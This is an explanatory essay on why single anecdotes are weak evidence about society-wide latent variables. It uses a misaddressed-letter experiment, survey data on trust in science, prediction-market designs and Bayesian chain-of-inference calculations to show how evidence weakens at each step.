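# Matching the level of evidence to the level of the question: why anecdotes say little about society-wide variables

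## Latent variables, indicators and levels of evidence

Many questions about societies concern a broad quantity that nobody observes directly, such as how competent a government is or how well a country will cope with a new technology. People often answer them with a narrow observation. For example, a traveller posts a letter abroad with the wrong address and never sees it again. Some clerk probably threw it away, and the traveller tells friends that the country's government does not work. The traveller is judging a whole state, including its courts, schools, tax offices and many thousands of other clerks, by how one clerk handled one letter. The lost letter is only weak evidence about the quality of that state, and we can calculate roughly how weak.

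In *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), Chong, La Porta and two other economists ran the traveller's test deliberately. They posted ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of the five largest cities, addressed to businesses and streets that did not exist. Every country had signed a postal convention that obliges it to return such letters, and the sender's country pays for the return. About 59% of the letters came back in the year or so that the economists kept count. All ten came back from Norway, Canada and Japan, and also from Algeria and Barbados, while none came back from Russia, Egypt or Panama.

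### The basic terms

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that people infer from the things it influences. An indicator is an observable thing whose value depends partly on the latent variable. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a paper on the measurement of psychological traits, has a very simple example: skill at mathematics is latent, and it causes the answer that a person gives when asked whether two plus two equals four. The word "partly" matters, because people also guess, or misread the question. Researchers who build questionnaires put this into an equation, which *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* gives as

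yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here η is the latent variable, yᵢ is the value of indicator i, λᵢ is how strongly that indicator responds to η, and εᵢ is everything else that affects yᵢ. When λᵢ is small or εᵢ varies widely, yᵢ is weak evidence about η.

For a lost letter, εᵢ is large, partly because postal technology differs between countries. Sorting machines can detect a false address if the country's postcode database lists every street, but some databases list only towns, so a person has to notice the mistake. A diligent postal clerk with an old database may therefore well lose the letter. Chong and colleagues found that such technology, together with the number of letter boxes per postal worker, accounted for about 30% of the variation between countries in returned letters per worker.

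The same equation applies to whole countries. To score a country on a dimension such as control of corruption, the World Bank treats each of its data sources as a linear function of an unobserved level of governance plus an error term. It then takes a weighted average of the sources, giving more weight to those that correlate more strongly with the others. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, also use a latent variable model to estimate state capacity, roughly a state's ability to get things done. The appendix to their *State Capacity Dataset* lists 21 indicators that went into the model.

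The level of a variable or an observation is how broad a thing it describes, from one act by one person up to a whole society over years. A neighbour's late tax refund is low on this scale and the fairness of a national tax system is high. A low-level observation describes one act, person, office or moment, and a high-level question is about a latent variable that covers many people, institutions or events. Social scientists make a related distinction between the unit of observation, which is the thing each record in the data describes, and the unit of analysis, which is the thing the conclusion is about. In the postal experiment, the unit of observation is a letter and the unit of analysis is a country. It is normal for the two units to differ, as when pollsters question individuals to learn about an electorate. However, assuming that a relationship found among groups also holds among individuals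 is the ecological fallacy, and assuming the reverse is the atomistic fallacy.

An anecdote is a report of a single case that no sampling rule selected, such as a friend's story about a rude nurse or the traveller's story about a lost letter. A letter that the economists sent to Egypt also disappeared, but it is not an anecdote, because they had decided in advance where to write and would have counted the letter whether or not it disappeared.

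The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a visitor comes in with a wet umbrella. The chance of this might be 80% if it is raining and 2% if it is dry, so the likelihood ratio for rain is 40. If the visitor comes in yawning, the ratio is close to 1, since people yawn about as often in dry weather as in wet.

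### Aggregation and generality

"Level" can mean aggregation or generality, and people arguing about evidence often switch between the two. Aggregation is how many people and organizations an observation combines, from one clerk to an office to a country. Generality is how wide a range of tasks and occasions it covers, from one decision to a crisis to competence in general. An observation can be higher on one than on the other. A country's death toll in a single heatwave covers millions of people but only one event, while the thirty-year record of an official who has held a dozen posts is fairly general even though it describes one person.

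Gathering more observations of the same kind increases aggregation but not generality. Chong and colleagues compared each country's share of returned letters with other measures of its government. The share had a correlation of 0.56 with a rating of bureaucratic quality across 132 countries, but only −0.26 with reports that teacher absenteeism hinders education a lot, across 70 countries. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance that two measures share, which is about 31% for bureaucratic quality and 7% for teacher absenteeism. Some of this difference may come from noise in the school measure or from the different sets of countries. Still, sending a thousand letters per country instead of ten would mainly give a more precise estimate of how well each country returns letters, and would leave most of the question about teachers unanswered.

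Forecasters face the same difficulty. In a prediction market people bet on future events, and each bet needs an objective way to settle it, so the questions tend to be narrow. *Latent variables for prediction markets* gives examples from the war in Ukraine, such as whether Leopard tanks would be in service there by June 2023, or whether Belarus would invade from the north by the end of that year. Its author mainly wanted to know how well Ukraine's defence was going overall. Separate odds on the narrow questions can't settle that, because the same odds fit both a war that one side is about to win outright, with the winner still unknown, and a muddled war in which each side wins in some places. To tell these apart, one has to know how strongly the outcomes correlate. If they nearly all go the same way, any one of them is good evidence about the rest.

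### Common causes and networks

There are two classical accounts of why indicators correlate, and they differ in what a single indicator is worth.

On the common-cause account, the latent variable causes the indicators. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with hot water. A thermometer shows the temperature, and so does an attempt to boil an egg. Neither affects the other, and they agree only because both depend on the temperature. Once a person knows the temperature exactly, the thermometer reading doesn't help them predict what will happen to the egg. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, call this property local independence. Whatever one indicator reveals about the common cause is therefore also evidence about every other indicator, including those nobody has observed.

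On the network account, the indicators influence one another, and the "variable" summarizes their state. In Epskamp and colleagues' example of depression, bad sleep may lead to loss of energy, which may lower self-esteem, which may start a person brooding, which makes the other symptoms worse. *The Dialectical Relationship Between Burnout and Work Engagement* likewise treats burnout as a system of interrelated variables, with no separate condition behind the exhaustion and cynicism. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) also lists an arrangement in which the indicators together cause the latent variable, much as education and income make up a score for socio-economic status.

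A single indicator usually means less on the network account. It is one component of the total, and it carries information about the other components only as far as its links reach. Epskamp and colleagues give a small network in which this is easy to calculate. Three parts stand in a row, each in a state xᵢ of +1 or −1, and the probability of any combination of states is proportional to

exp(Σ τᵢxᵢ + Σ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

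where τᵢ is a part's own leaning towards one state and ωᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between two parts. Physicists know this as the Ising model and first used it for magnets. In the example the middle part has a link of strength 0.5 to each of its neighbours, the two end parts have no link to each other, and all three lean slightly towards −1. Imagine that the parts are a post office, a finance ministry and a school board, and that +1 means "works well". From the probabilities in the example it follows that the ministry works well 67% of the time when the post office does, and 22% of the time when it does not. For the school board, one link further on, the figures are 54% and 33%. The gap has fallen from about 45 percentage points to 21 in a single step, and real states have many more than three parts.

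This does not hold for every network, however. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, consider one in which every part has a link of the same strength to every other part. The mutual influence then enters the formula as the square of the sum of all the xᵢ, and an old identity applies to the exponential of any square:

exp(a²) = ∫ exp(2aθ − θ²)/√π dθ

The right-hand side contains no square of a. It has a new unobserved quantity θ instead, and for any given value of θ the parts are independent of one another. This makes it a common-cause model, specifically the Rasch model, a standard model of test scores in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability and the difficulty of the question. The two models assign the same probability to every possible set of observations, so in a dense and even network one indicator is exactly as informative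 as it would be under a common cause. An indicator is less informative when links are sparse or uneven, as in the row of three, whose pattern of correlations no single common cause could produce.

Where the two models coincide, passive observation cannot show which is right, but Epskamp and colleagues point out that an experiment can. If a doctor cures a patient's insomnia and nothing else, the network account implies that feelings of worthlessness should also ease, while the common-cause account implies that they should not. Similarly, if a government buys its post office a better database, the common-cause account implies that the letters will come back but the courts will stay as slow as before.

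Governments probably fit a mixture of the common-cause and network accounts. Chong and colleagues found that countries which hire officials for skill and merit return more letters per postal worker, and a hiring rule can affect many offices at once, as a common cause would. Hanson and Sigman expect the core dimensions of state capacity to support one another, as in a network, but they estimate capacity with a latent variable model. Researchers disagree about whether this is legitimate. Epskamp and colleagues consider it unjustified reification to treat a summary of interacting parts as the cause of those parts. Guyon, Falissard and Kop (2017), in *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology*, reply that a property can emerge from a complex system and still be real, and that researchers may study it through its manifestations without first mapping the system. A person therefore needs some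 reason to think the parts of a state are related before inferring much about the courts from how the post office performs.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, that is, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. In this form the rule is

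odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

It follows from the ordinary form of the rule, in which the probability of a claim given the evidence equals P(claim) × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence). If we write the same expression for the claim being false and divide the first by the second, P(evidence) cancels.

Chong and colleagues report the share of letters returned from countries in each of four income groups, and these shares give a likelihood ratio for a single lost letter. Income is a proxy for the quality of government, which was not observable in the experiment.

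| Income group | Countries | Letters that came back | Letters that did not | Likelihood ratio of one lost letter, against high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 39 | 84.9% | 15.1% | 1 |
| Upper middle | 38 | 66.8% | 33.2% | 2.2 |
| Lower middle | 39 | 55.9% | 44.1% | 2.9 |
| Low | 38 | 32.1% | 67.9% | 4.5 |

If someone picks a country at random from the high-income and low-income groups and sends it one misaddressed letter, the initial odds that the country is low-income are 38 to 39, or about 0.97. If the letter does not come back, multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 4.5 gives odds of about 4.4 to 1, or an 81% probability that the country is low-income.

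One letter shifts the probability this much largely because the two groups compared are at opposite ends of the income scale. Between lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries, the likelihood ratio is only 44.1/33.2, or 1.33, and the same lost letter raises the probability of the poorer group from 51% to 58%. Disputes about whether a government is competent are more often like this second comparison, between a somewhat better and a somewhat worse description of the same state. They also tend to be about competence in general, and a lost letter is less direct evidence of that than of the quality of the postal service.

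Low-level evidence is therefore usually weak evidence on a high-level question. It is seldom worthless, because an observation is worthless only if its likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and lost letters are more common where governments work badly. It can even be decisive, since a single lost letter would refute the worldwide claim that signatories of the postal convention return every misaddressed letter. The individual case is also the right thing to study if the question is how a letter gets lost.

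## How to tell whether an observation is too fine-grained for the question

Few observations come with likelihood ratios like the ones for lost letters, so people usually have to judge without figures whether an observation bears on a high-level question. One way is to state the latent variable precisely, write down the levels between it and the observation, and list what else could have caused the observation. They can then ask whether such a case would also have turned up if the latent variable had the opposite value, and whether the opposite case would have moved their belief the other way.

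"Is public trust in science falling?" is a good question to practise on, because people answer it with very different kinds of evidence. Here are five observations, roughly from the lowest level to the highest:

1. A man's aunt refuses a vaccine that her doctor recommends.
2. The United States has almost 3,900 measles cases in 2026, its worst outbreak in three decades, as Gale reports in *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey*.
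3. The share of American adults who trust health advice from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal agency, falls from 77% to 50% in about a year, according to HealthDay's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* (2026).
4. Researchers question 71,922 people in 68 countries and find that most of them trust scientists, according to University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science*.
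5. A survey that has tracked American opinion since 2016 finds that 77% of adults have confidence in scientists in October 2025, compared with 87% in April 2020, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (2026).

### Stating the question

As it stands, the question names no population, no period and no outcomes, and the answer depends on all three.

Wellcome, a health research foundation in London, runs a worldwide survey of attitudes to science called the Global Monitor. In the 108 countries that took part in 2018, 2020 and 2025, the share of people with at least some trust in science rose from 77% to 80% and then fell to 72%, according to Eurasia Review's *Trust In Science Falls Fastest Among Those Left Behind*. So trust fell across these countries as a whole. But Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Umfrage in über 100 Ländern* reports that trust in Western and Southern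 Europe was higher in 2025 than in 2018, while in sub-Saharan Africa it fell from each round to the next. In Brazil, it rose from 64% to 74% between 2018 and 2025, according to Mediafax's *Situația financiară și încrederea în știință, o legătură neașteptată*.

The period matters just as much. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026) puts American confidence in scientists at 76% in 2016, 87% in April 2020, 73% in 2023 and 77% in October 2025. The trend up to October 2025 depends on the starting date. Confidence has barely changed since 2016, but it has fallen ten points since April 2020 and risen four since 2023.

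An outcome such as "trust" might mean some trust or a lot of it. Pearson (2026), in *The surprising truth about trust in science*, describes a British survey in which 84% of people had at least some trust in science. The share with a lot of trust had dropped from 63% in 2020 to 34%.

A more usable question would be whether American adults' trust in scientists has fallen since April 2020, judging by what they say about scientists, whether they follow scientific advice and whether they support public spending on research.

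### Writing down the levels and the other causes

The aunt's refusal is at least five steps away from this variable. She refused one vaccine on one day. From that, the nephew has to infer her view of vaccines in general, then her view of scientists, then the views of other people like her, then the views of the whole country, and finally a change over several years. The inference can fail at any step.

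Attitudes to vaccines are a particularly weak guide to trust in scientists. In the first Global Monitor, 88% of Western Europeans had high or medium trust in scientists, but only 59% believed that vaccines were safe, according to Taipei Times' *Rising lack of trust in authority a serious danger to public health* (2019). In North Africa, 61% had that much trust in scientists and 85% believed that vaccines were safe. Ranking the two regions' trust in scientists by their attitudes to vaccines would put them in the wrong order.

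It also helps to list what else could have caused the observation before deciding what it means. The aunt may have had a bad reaction to her last injection, or she may dislike needles. She may never have seen the disease, as is common in rich countries because vaccines work there. Or she may dislike being told what to do. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a specialist in science communication whom Pearson interviewed, argues that people often object to the policies that follow from science rather than to the science. If there are many other possible causes and they are common, the observation is probably weak evidence.

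### Would the case have turned up anyway?

The nephew should now ask whether he would still have come across a case like this if trust had held steady since 2020. Any similar case counts, because he would have drawn the same conclusion from a cousin who refused a different vaccine.

Gale gives figures from the latest Global Monitor that allow a rough answer. Worldwide, 15% of people say they don't get vaccines at all when a doctor or nurse recommends one. Of these refusers, 18% trust science a lot, compared with 26% of all respondents. So about 10% of people who trust science a lot refuse vaccines (0.15 × 0.18 / 0.26), and about 17% of everyone else does. Refusal does go with lower trust. But even if everybody trusted science a lot and 10% of them still refused, a man with a dozen relatives who decided independently would have a 72% chance of finding at least one refuser among them, so he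 would probably have had his story anyway.

### Would the opposite case have counted?

Suppose instead that the aunt had accepted the vaccine. Would her nephew have concluded that trust in science was holding up? If not, he is making a mistake in probability, as a short derivation shows. Let H be the claim that trust has fallen and E the aunt's refusal. Before he knows what she will decide, the probability of H is an average over the two possibilities:

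P(H) = P(H|E) P(E) + P(H|not E) P(not E)

Here P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. Because P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1, we can subtract P(H) from both sides and get

0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)] P(E) + [P(H|not E) − P(H)] P(not E)

Each bracket is how far one of the outcomes would move his belief. The two movements cancel when weighted by how likely the outcomes are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and statisticians know it as the law of total expectation.

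For example, suppose the nephew gives H a 50% probability and thinks there is a 10% chance that his aunt will refuse the vaccine. If a refusal would raise his belief to 59%, an acceptance has to lower it to 49%, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. He would have to lower his belief by about a percentage point every time a relative got vaccinated. Hardly anyone does this, partly because people rarely tell stories about relatives who accept vaccines.

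The expected rises and falls in confidence have to cancel because a person who expected to be more confident tomorrow, whatever happened, would already have reason to be more confident today. If trust has fallen, good evidence will tend to strengthen the nephew's belief, but he cannot count on that beforehand because he does not yet know whether trust has fallen.

The two tests are mathematically equivalent, since if refusals are more common when trust has fallen, acceptances must be less common. Asking both questions is still useful because each helps people notice a different mistake. People who forget how common refusals are will realize it when they imagine steady trust, and imagining an acceptance will show people whether they would have explained it away.

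### Sorting the five observations

The aunt's refusal is much too fine-grained. It is five steps away from the variable, it has many other possible causes, and the nephew would probably have met a case like it anyway.

The measles outbreak involves far more people but is still too narrow. Measles spreads where unvaccinated people live close together, so a small minority in a few places can produce a national record. Gale notes that childhood vaccination rates in many American communities are now too low to prevent outbreaks, so the outbreak is decent evidence about vaccination there. Opinion across the country has moved much less. HealthDay reports that 89% of Americans regard childhood vaccines as safe, down from 94% at the peak of the pandemic. Attitudes to vaccines and trust in science can also move in different directions. Pearson reports that belief in the importance of vaccines for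 children fell in 52 of 55 countries during the pandemic, but Wellcome recorded its highest level of trust in science in 2020.

The national poll showing a fall in trust in the CDC covers enough people to be good evidence about the CDC, but it is weak evidence about trust in scientists because it concerns one agency under new leadership. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Democrats who trusted the agency's advice fell from 92% to 34%, while the share of Republicans rose from 63% to 67%. A general loss of trust in science would be unlikely to produce this pattern, especially since Democrats have more confidence in scientists than Republicans do (90% compared with 65% in Pew's latest survey). A change of president would produce it easily. SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* supports this explanation, reporting that in February 2026 the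 public was significantly more confident in the career scientists at the CDC and two other agencies than in their leaders.

The 68-country study measured the right variable, trust in scientists. In 2022–23, the researchers asked people 12 questions about scientists' competence, integrity, openness and benevolence, and the average score was 3.6 out of 5. This is strong evidence on whether trust is low. But they ran the survey only once, and they could have obtained the same score whether trust was rising or falling. Even though it covers half the world, the survey is too fine-grained in time and gives almost no evidence on whether trust is falling.

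Pew's repeated survey matches the level of the question. It covers the right population and period, and it uses the same wording each time. Pew asked 2,565 people the question about scientists in October 2025, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so chance alone would not produce a ten-point fall. A ten-point rise would clearly have counted against the claim.

The list of other causes is still useful here. Between 2020 and 2023, confidence fell in all eight groups that Pew asked about, including the police, the military and religious leaders. Confidence in scientists fell 14 points, and confidence in school principals fell 17. The survey therefore shows that trust in scientists fell, but it is much weaker evidence that scientists did something to cause it.

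### Choosing a basket of indicators

Even Pew's question covers only what people say about scientists, which is one of the three outcomes in the restated question. To check a vague variable more fully, one can choose several concrete indicators and decide beforehand what change in each would count as a fall. Apart from the variable itself, the indicators should have different causes, so that a single scandal or badly worded question does not move them all. At least one should have a plausible chance of contradicting the person's own view.

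*Latent variables for prediction markets* points out that a basket needs at least three indicators. With two, nobody can tell which one follows the latent variable more closely. Suppose two indicators have a correlation of 0.36. If the latent variable is all they have in common, 0.36 is the product of their correlations with it. Those correlations could be 0.6 and 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, or 0.4 and 0.9. With a third indicator, there are three products and three unknowns, and normally only one solution fits, apart from the choice of which direction to call "up".

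Pew Research Center asks several questions that could go into a basket for the United States:

| Indicator | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists | 86% | 73% | 77% |
| Thinks science has had a mostly positive effect on society | 73% | 57% | 61% |
| Thinks government investments in research are usually worthwhile | 82% (by telephone) | 78% | 84% |

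Two of the three indicators are lower than in 2019, and all three are higher than in 2023. So trust is probably lower than before the pandemic, but it does not seem to be falling now. All three figures come from one organisation's polls, so the basket would be better with a figure from another survey and one for behaviour, such as vaccination rates.

### Prediction markets on a latent variable

Someone still has to decide how much each indicator in a basket should count. *Latent variables for prediction markets* proposes to let traders decide. One of its examples is when AI will write code better than people. Nobody can settle a bet on that directly, but people can settle bets on narrower questions: whether an AI beats the best people on a particular programming benchmark, whether it wins a programming competition, whether the computer scientist Scott Aaronson declares on his blog that AI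 is now the better coder, and whether the number of human software engineers halves.

The market treats these as indicators of an unobserved quantity η. It starts with a bell curve for η, which represents how strong AI coding might turn out to be, and gives each indicator an S-shaped curve for the probability of "yes" at each value of η:

P(yesᵢ|η) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aᵢη + bᵢ)))

The number aᵢ measures how closely indicator i follows η, and bᵢ measures how easily it comes out as "yes". In the market's model, the indicators are independent for any given value of η, so multiplying their probabilities and averaging the product over the bell curve gives the probability of each combination of answers.

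Traders bet by changing these curves. An AI researcher who has found a better training method, and knows nothing about Aaronson's blog, can shift the bell curve for η upwards. Somebody who knows that the benchmark has shortcuts can leave η alone and change only the benchmark's curve. When all the narrow questions have their answers, each trader receives

log P(what happened | new curves) − log P(what happened | old curves)

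A trader who doubled the probability of the actual combination of answers gains log 2, and one who halved it loses the same amount. Nobody has to observe η to settle the bets. More indicators make the bets less noisy, but the signal-to-noise ratio grows roughly with the square root of their number, so doubling it takes about four times as many indicators.

One critic of the proposal doubted that such a simple model could handle something as complicated as a war, and thought ordinary markets would work as well. For example, people could bet on whether China will invade Taiwan by 2030 and, in a conditional market, on whether it will invade if it has a recession first. People's direct bets on η would then provide most of the predictive power, and the indicators would add little. The author agreed that structures of conditional markets would be better for predicting η automatically from the indicators,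 but valued the proposal as an objective way to score people's own predictions about something that has no objective definition.

This reply is stronger for some questions than for others. An invasion is usually easy to recognise, so a plain market can handle it, although the wording can still go wrong. For example, a market conditional on China declaring war would fail if China attacked without a declaration, as Russia did in Ukraine. No single event could settle a question about trust in science, so the critic's alternative would need a stand-in, such as one year's figure from Pew. The author has since become somewhat less enthusiastic, and now thinks that public debate needs a way to trace outcomes to their root causes more than it needs better predictions.

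### Common mistakes

Perhaps the most common mistake is to offer evidence for one claim as evidence for another, as when someone cites the CDC poll to show that Americans have lost faith in science. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this "evidence mismatch" and finds it in several forecasts about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, for example, reasons from AI systems that match a smart high-school student on some tasks to future systems that match a PhD on all tasks. Other forecasters extrapolate from the work of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The post objects that METR's tasks cover a limited domain. It argues that coding has progressed quickly because computers can check the answers without human help, and that this progress is no evidence about other fields. It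 also criticises a question about artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus, because a system without general intelligence could arguably meet the criteria.

Commenters replied that limited evidence is still evidence. One pointed out that medical researchers learn from animals and cell cultures, although neither reproduces human disease exactly. The post's author answered that "evidence" here meant studies that withstand scrutiny, as in evidence-based policy, and that without a standard like that, a creationist could present the existence of life as evidence of design.

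The two tests give a more precise answer than either side did. METR's results are some evidence about AI in general, because forecasters would surely have expected less of it if METR had found no progress. But METR could have obtained similar results if AI were improving mainly at programming, so a claim about all tasks also needs indicators from other fields.

People also redefine the question to fit the story they have. When someone challenges the nephew, he may decide that by "trust in science" he meant acceptance of vaccines. That is a good question, but he should then give up the claim about science. People can also choose the period to fit the story. Pearson quotes a 2025 executive order in which President Trump said that confidence in scientists had fallen significantly over the last five years. Pew's figures support this, but the five years begin at the April 2020 peak, and the figures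 show almost no change since 2016.

Some high-level labels are so loose that no outcome could contradict them. Someone who believes that "institutions are broken" can cite a measles outbreak as proof, and if the health authorities stop it quickly, can reply that institutions only work in an emergency. Yudkowsky takes an older example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and described their trials in 1631. In these trials, a bad life was taken as proof of guilt, and so was a good life, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. Both cannot be evidence of guilt, because if a bad life makes guilt more likely, a good life must make it less likely.

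The remedy is to name in advance an outcome that would count against the label. People who use the phrase "crisis of trust" badly need such a test. Pearson reports that the Pontifical Academy of Sciences planned a meeting about such a crisis for September 2026. But when Wellcome presented its latest figures, including the fall to 72%, Mark Henderson, its executive director of corporate affairs and engagement, said there was no crisis or wholesale collapse, according to Eurasia Review. Wellcome plans a new edition every year until 2032, alternating between interviews and statistics, so the next statistics should appear in 2028. Anyone who believes in the crisis can write down now which figure would change their mind.

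## How far one low-level observation can move a high-level belief

Suppose a woman reads that, early in a pandemic, a health agency stopped a laboratory from using a test that worked, and she concludes that her society will respond badly to AI. People have drawn the same conclusion from the response to COVID-19. We can calculate how far the story should move her belief by assigning a probability to each step between the story and the conclusion. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the ones below are illustrative.

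### A chain with three links

Suppose that the AI response will be either good or bad, that the general competence of institutions is either high or low, and that the pandemic response was either good or bad. The woman either finds a story of a blocked test or does not. The inputs are:

- Competence is high with probability 0.6 if the AI response will be good, and 0.4 if it will be bad.
- The pandemic response is bad with probability 0.4 if competence is high, and 0.7 if it is low.
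- The woman finds a story with probability 0.9 if the pandemic response was bad, and 0.5 if it was good.

The last figure is as high as 0.5 because even a good response involves thousands of decisions, and journalists will write about some of the bad ones.

We also assume that once the woman knows whether the pandemic response was bad, she learns nothing more about competence or AI from the story. Likewise, once she knows whether competence is high, she learns nothing more about AI from the pandemic. Philosophers call this screening off, and it is the same local independence as between the thermometer and the egg.

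For the pandemic response, the likelihood ratio is simply 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. For competence, the woman has to allow for both kinds of pandemic response:

P(story | low competence) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

P(story | high competence) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

The likelihood ratio for low competence is 0.78/0.66, or about 1.18. For the AI response, she has to allow for both levels of competence:

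P(story | bad AI response) = 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.732

P(story | good AI response) = 0.4 × 0.78 + 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.708

This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.03.

| Claim | Probability of the story if the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pandemic response was bad | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% |
| Competence is low | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1.18 | 54% |
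| The AI response will be bad | 0.732 | 0.708 | 1.03 | 51% |

The last column starts each claim at 50% to make the rows easy to compare. Someone who gave even odds on the AI response and accepted the other inputs would start at 55% for a bad pandemic response, and the story would raise that to 69%. Their belief about AI would rise only from 50% to 50.8%.

Finding no story would move her belief further, to 47.9%, because she expects to find one 72% of the time and would be more surprised not to.

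### Why the evidence weakens at each step

Both 0.78 and 0.66 are weighted averages of 0.9 and 0.5, because a society with low competence may have responded well to the pandemic and one with high competence may have responded badly. Two weighted averages of the same pair of numbers are closer together than the numbers themselves, unless each puts all its weight on a different number. The next step takes weighted averages of 0.78 and 0.66, so the probabilities move closer together again.

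We can calculate how much closer. The probability of the story, given any level of competence, is

0.5 + (0.9 − 0.5) × P(bad pandemic response | competence)

When competence changes from high to low, the probability of a bad pandemic response rises by 0.7 − 0.4, so the probability of the story rises by 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. The same argument works for the next link, and the gap for the whole chain is therefore the product of the gaps for the links:

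0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024

This gap is the difference between 0.732 and 0.708. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) describes Dobrushin's coefficient, a more general version of the gap that also covers links with more than two possible values. The same multiplication shrank the gap in the row of post office, finance ministry and school board.

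Philosophers have proposed many measures of how strongly evidence supports a claim besides gaps and likelihood ratios, and these often disagree. Roche and Shogenji (2014), in *Dwindling Confirmation*, proved that support weakens under any measure that satisfies a condition called the Weak Law of Likelihood, as all thirteen of the main measures they list do. Under this condition, evidence must support claim A more than claim B if it is more probable when A is true than when B is true, and less probable when A is false than when B is false. In the table, the probability of the story falls from row to row when the claim is true and rises when it is false, so every one of these measures must give less support to each claim than to the one above it. The proof assumes screening off, and also that no claim in the chain logically guarantees the next or follows from it with certainty.

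The theorem does not determine how much support is lost. Using one measure of support, the probability of a claim after the evidence divided by its probability before, Roche and Shogenji found that two links could each have a strength of about 100,000 while the whole chain had a strength of about 1.01. This can happen if the middle claim starts out so improbable that it is still improbable after becoming 100,000 times more probable.

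Rare events cause trouble in courts for a similar reason. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, studied evidence that bears on guilt only through several steps. For example, if a witness reports seeing the defendant's car at the scene of a crime, the jury has to ask whether the car was there, then whether the defendant was, and then whether the defendant committed the crime.

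The strength of a story as evidence for a claim depends on how common the event it describes is, as well as on how much likelier the event is under that claim than under another. An event could be four times as likely under one claim as under another because its probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10, or because they are 0.04 and 0.01. Suppose a story about the event turns up with probability 0.9 if the event happened and 0.5 if it did not. The likelihood ratio of the story is then 0.66/0.54, or 1.22, in the common case, but only 0.516/0.504, or 1.02, in the rare one. When an event is rare, most stories about it are false alarms, so people need a more reliable source before they rely on one.

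Many stories also reach people second-hand, which adds another link to the chain. Suppose a friend mentions a blocked test with probability 0.8 if there is such a story and 0.3 if the friend has mixed it up with something else. The gap for the whole chain halves to 0.012, and the likelihood ratio for a bad AI response falls to about 1.02. American courts are stricter. According to *Hearsay, Double Hearsay, and Bayesian Updates*, a party that wants to use an out-of-court statement that quotes another has to verify each one independently, and if either fails, the court excludes the whole document. Under Bayes' rule, the woman can still use a second-hand story, but she has to discount it for every link.

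### The ceiling on the likelihood ratio

The woman may reply that her story is unusually well documented, since she has the agency's letter, the laboratory's data and a recording of the official. This evidence makes her more certain about what happened in the pandemic, but she can learn only a limited amount about AI from it.

If she learned for certain that the pandemic response was bad, her probability that the AI response will be bad would rise from 50% to 52.7%. A bad pandemic response has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58 if the AI response will be bad, and 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52 if it will be good, so the likelihood ratio is 0.58/0.52, or about 1.12. A story that bears on AI only through the pandemic response can't raise her probability above 52.7%.

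To prove it, let b be the probability of a bad pandemic response if the AI response will be bad, and g the same probability if the AI response will be good. Let s be the probability of the story if the pandemic response was bad, and t if it was good. The likelihood ratio of the story for a bad AI response is then

LR = [bs + (1 − b)t] / [gs + (1 − g)t]

Now let w = gs / [gs + (1 − g)t], which is a number between 0 and 1. Substituting it gives

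LR = w × b/g + (1 − w) × (1 − b)/(1 − g)

So the likelihood ratio is a weighted average of b/g, the ratio if the pandemic response was certainly bad, and (1 − b)/(1 − g), the ratio if it was certainly good. It must therefore lie between those two values, which here are 1.115 and 0.875. The weight w is about 0.66, which gives an average of 1.03, as before. A better story changes s and t, and therefore w, but it doesn't change b or g.

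The ceiling of 1.12 applies to anything she could learn about the pandemic response, including the report of a full public inquiry. She could not get past it by collecting more stories about the same pandemic, however many she found, and a separate problem is that those stories are not independent of one another.

Each link limits the likelihood ratio of the whole chain. If she knew for certain that competence was low, the likelihood ratio for a bad AI response would be 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and even odds would become 60%. No evidence that bears on AI only through competence can have a higher ratio. Schum and Martin give the general rule that a chain of this kind cannot be stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is. Under screening off, a weak link does as much damage near the evidence as near the conclusion. The weakest link sets only an upper limit, and a long chain can be much weaker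 than that. The three links here have ratios of 1.8, 1.75 and 1.5, and together they give only 1.03.

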